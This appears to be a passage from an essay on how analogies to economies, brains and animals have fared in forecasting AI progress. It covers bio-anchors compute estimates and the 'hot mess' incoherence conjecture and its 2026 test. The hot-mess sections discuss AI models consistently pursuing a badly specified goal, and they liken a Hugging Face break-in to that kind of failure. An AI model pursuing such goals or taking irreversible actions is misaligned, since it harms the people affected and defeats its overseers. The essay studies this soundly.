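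Progress has so far been about as gradual as Hanson expected. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that AI has improved in step with the computing power used to train it, and that the trends have changed pace noticeably only twice, around 2010 and 2024. But developers made this progress by training larger and larger versions of one general kind of network, not by collecting tools. These networks learned to translate, write code and answer medical questions without anyone designing a module for each.

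Drexler's picture fits AI products better than the models behind them. Companies sell AI as many different services, and teams of AI agents divide up their work, but the same general model often does all the work.

Hanson was therefore right that progress would be gradual, but his view of intelligence as a collection of many tools doesn't explain why. Companies bought more computing power at a fairly steady rate, which would have made progress gradual whether AI consisted of many tools or a single network. Better training methods also contributed, and these may well have accumulated through small innovations. If so, his comparison with economies, though not his comparison with brains, deserves some credit for the forecast.

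The sudden jump that Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution has not happened, but it is too early to reject his forecast. A jump seems most likely once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, and Alexander judged in 2026 that this had barely begun to have an effect.

### Networks of neurons

The history of artificial neural networks partly supports Yudkowsky's doubt in 2008 that resembling the brain would make them intelligent, even though nearly all leading AI systems now consist of them. They resembled brains about as closely in 1990 as in 2015 but were far more useful in 2015, so the resemblance can't explain the change on its own. Developers had much more data and computing power by 2015, and the largest training runs had begun to grow faster around 2010.

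A more careful analogy would have produced a better forecast. Brains have vastly more connections than the networks of 1990 had, so someone could have predicted that artificial networks would improve greatly as they grew. That prediction would have been right, and it would have given some idea of when to expect success. But nobody knows how well a very different kind of learning system would have performed with the same computing power and years of work.

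The analogy between brains and artificial neural networks may have been generative, in Ratti and Zuchowski's sense. Brains show that a large network of simple units can be intelligent, which gave researchers a reason to keep working on artificial networks when results were poor.

### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra turned the comparison of size into a numerical forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could match people, and when developers would be able to afford it. Several of her estimates started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in all animals' brains over the course of evolution. She combined the estimates in a weighted average to get a forecast centred on the 2050s.

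The calculation is simple in outline. If developers need N times as much computing power as they have now, and the amount they have grows by a factor of g each year, they will have to wait

log N / log g years.

"Effective compute" is the amount that grows, and it counts a better training method as extra computing power. A new method that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute.

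Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, as did Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. In 2025 John Crox checked the model against data from Epoch, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, and found that effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. The table applies the formula to a gap of N = 10¹², the rough size Alexander gives. Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave later dates.

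| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's figures | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| The same, with only the rate of improvement in training methods corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| Epoch's figures | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast training methods improve. Cotra assumed 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. She and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. In this simple version, the estimate of the computation needed would have to be about 300,000 times too high to delay the forecast as much as the error in growth did.

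The mistake came mainly from a second analogy, which attracted much less attention than the comparison with the brain. Cotra's main evidence on training methods was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. That is an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She lowered the figure for several reasons, including that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. But later work found that methods improve slowly on old, easy tasks, where researchers have already found the best savings, and much faster on the hardest current ones, which was a reason to raise the figure.

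Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main part. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong things, a criticism that has held up well. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, objected that she used single values for quantities she was unsure about, which made the forecast too confident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

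Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he distrusted the comparisons with biology and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete. No such approach had appeared when Alexander wrote his retrospective. But Yudkowsky's prediction about timing now looks better than Cotra's. He argued that human-level AI would probably come before the 2050s whichever approach succeeded, because people would look for a new one if the current one was slow.

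With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander points out that this matches current expectations, but the match does not show that the forecast is right or that the brain is a good guide to how much computation AI needs. The date also depends on the inputs chosen. One forecaster recalls putting different numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a date of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecasters' intuitions may be determining the date.

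Averaging the estimates did little harm. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one would barely have changed the predicted date. This may count in favor of combining several sources, or it may be luck. The estimates were not independent, since several used the same figure for the brain's computing power.

### The "hot mess" conjecture

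Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, conjectured that the more intelligent a system is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He pointed to humans, who seem to be the most intelligent animals but are inconsistent and often defeat their own purposes. He therefore doubted that a highly intelligent AI would relentlessly pursue a single wrong goal, as many people fear. If his conjecture holds for AI, AI failures should look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a plan.

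He tested the idea with 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entry's behaviour fits the pursuit of one fixed goal. Within each of three groups, living creatures, organisations and AI models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

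The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing when they ranked coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may call a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions. The pattern appeared in three categories, but the same eleven people ranked all three, so the results are weaker support than if different people had ranked each category.

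He did propose a shared cause. Acting only in pursuit of one goal is a severe constraint, and he expects it to be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. But he acknowledged that a less coherent system might still be more effective. If a system's ability rises from 10 to 100 while the share it applies coherently falls from 80% to 40%, its effective ability still rises from 8 to 40. A critic in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an online discussion of his post, similarly objected that the reassuring conclusion requires that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. People do a great deal of harm to animals that, according to the survey's pattern, would be more coherent than us.

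Three years later Sohl-Dickstein helped to test the conjecture directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same problem at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers measure incoherence as variance divided by total error.

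For a single pass-or-fail check on a piece of code, the formula oddly reduces to the model's pass rate, p. The error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance divided by error is p.

| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The second model is far more reliable, but it scores as far more incoherent because its few errors are inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still score higher on their measure of incoherence.

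The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, even though both were about equally accurate. The odd feature of the formula therefore doesn't explain the result.

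Size is closer to what the conjecture was about, but the results for it were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less coherent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

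Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay published online in 2026, objects that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability and is no evidence of whether they had the wrong goal.

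The essay also points out that coherence mostly stayed the same or increased with model size, and that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A system with almost no error could score very high on it and still be dangerous. One of the researchers accepted some of these points and said a more precise name would refer to how consistent a model's errors are across attempts. The conference abstract for *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", which the team later changed to "error-incoherence".

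The test is also limited because, as far as Hägele and colleagues could tell, the developers had not trained the models towards a wrong goal on these tasks. It therefore provides little evidence about a model that consistently pursues a goal its developers specified badly. The researchers worry that such errors would become the main kind as models become more capable. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks more like an error of this kind than a random failure, though one incident can't show which is more common.

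The analogy with animals and organisations has had modest success at best. Its central prediction, that more intelligent models would be less coherent, held only in some settings and on a narrow measure. The strongest result, that models become less coherent as the work gets longer, was not part of the original conjecture. Small errors tend to build up over many steps unless something corrects them, which explains the result more simply than the analogy does. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging several answers reduces the variance, but developers can't average irreversible actions. The models tested are also now well behind the leading ones.

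### What a fair record would need

We can't estimate how often analogies succeed from these four cases. They are well known because people kept arguing about them, while many other analogies have probably been forgotten. Even if someone had drawn four cases at random and two had clearly come true, the real success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 93%.

A fair record would consist of forecasts that people registered before anyone knew the outcome. Each would need a date, a probability, a reason why the structural feature should carry over from the source system to AI, and a statement of what would count as failure. Hanson's forecast of fairly continuous progress with some exceptions could be included only if he said how large an exception would refute it. People other than the forecasters would judge the results.

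The judges would have to score the reasons as well as the outcomes, because Hanson was right about the pace of progress, but his toolbox was not the reason. They would also need to compare each analogy's forecast with one that simply extends recent trends. If ten people made the same prediction from the same fact about brains, the judges should count that as one test of the analogy.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a realistic gain, such as the rise from 32% to 46% correct that Green and Armstrong found, a study would need about 190 independent forecasts for each method. Researchers can't collect that many about advanced AI itself, but they could collect short-range forecasts about each new generation of models. For example, forecasters could predict whether a developer's next model will divide language and reasoning between more distinct groups of neurons than its last one. Researchers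 with access to the model's weights could check the answer soon after its release.
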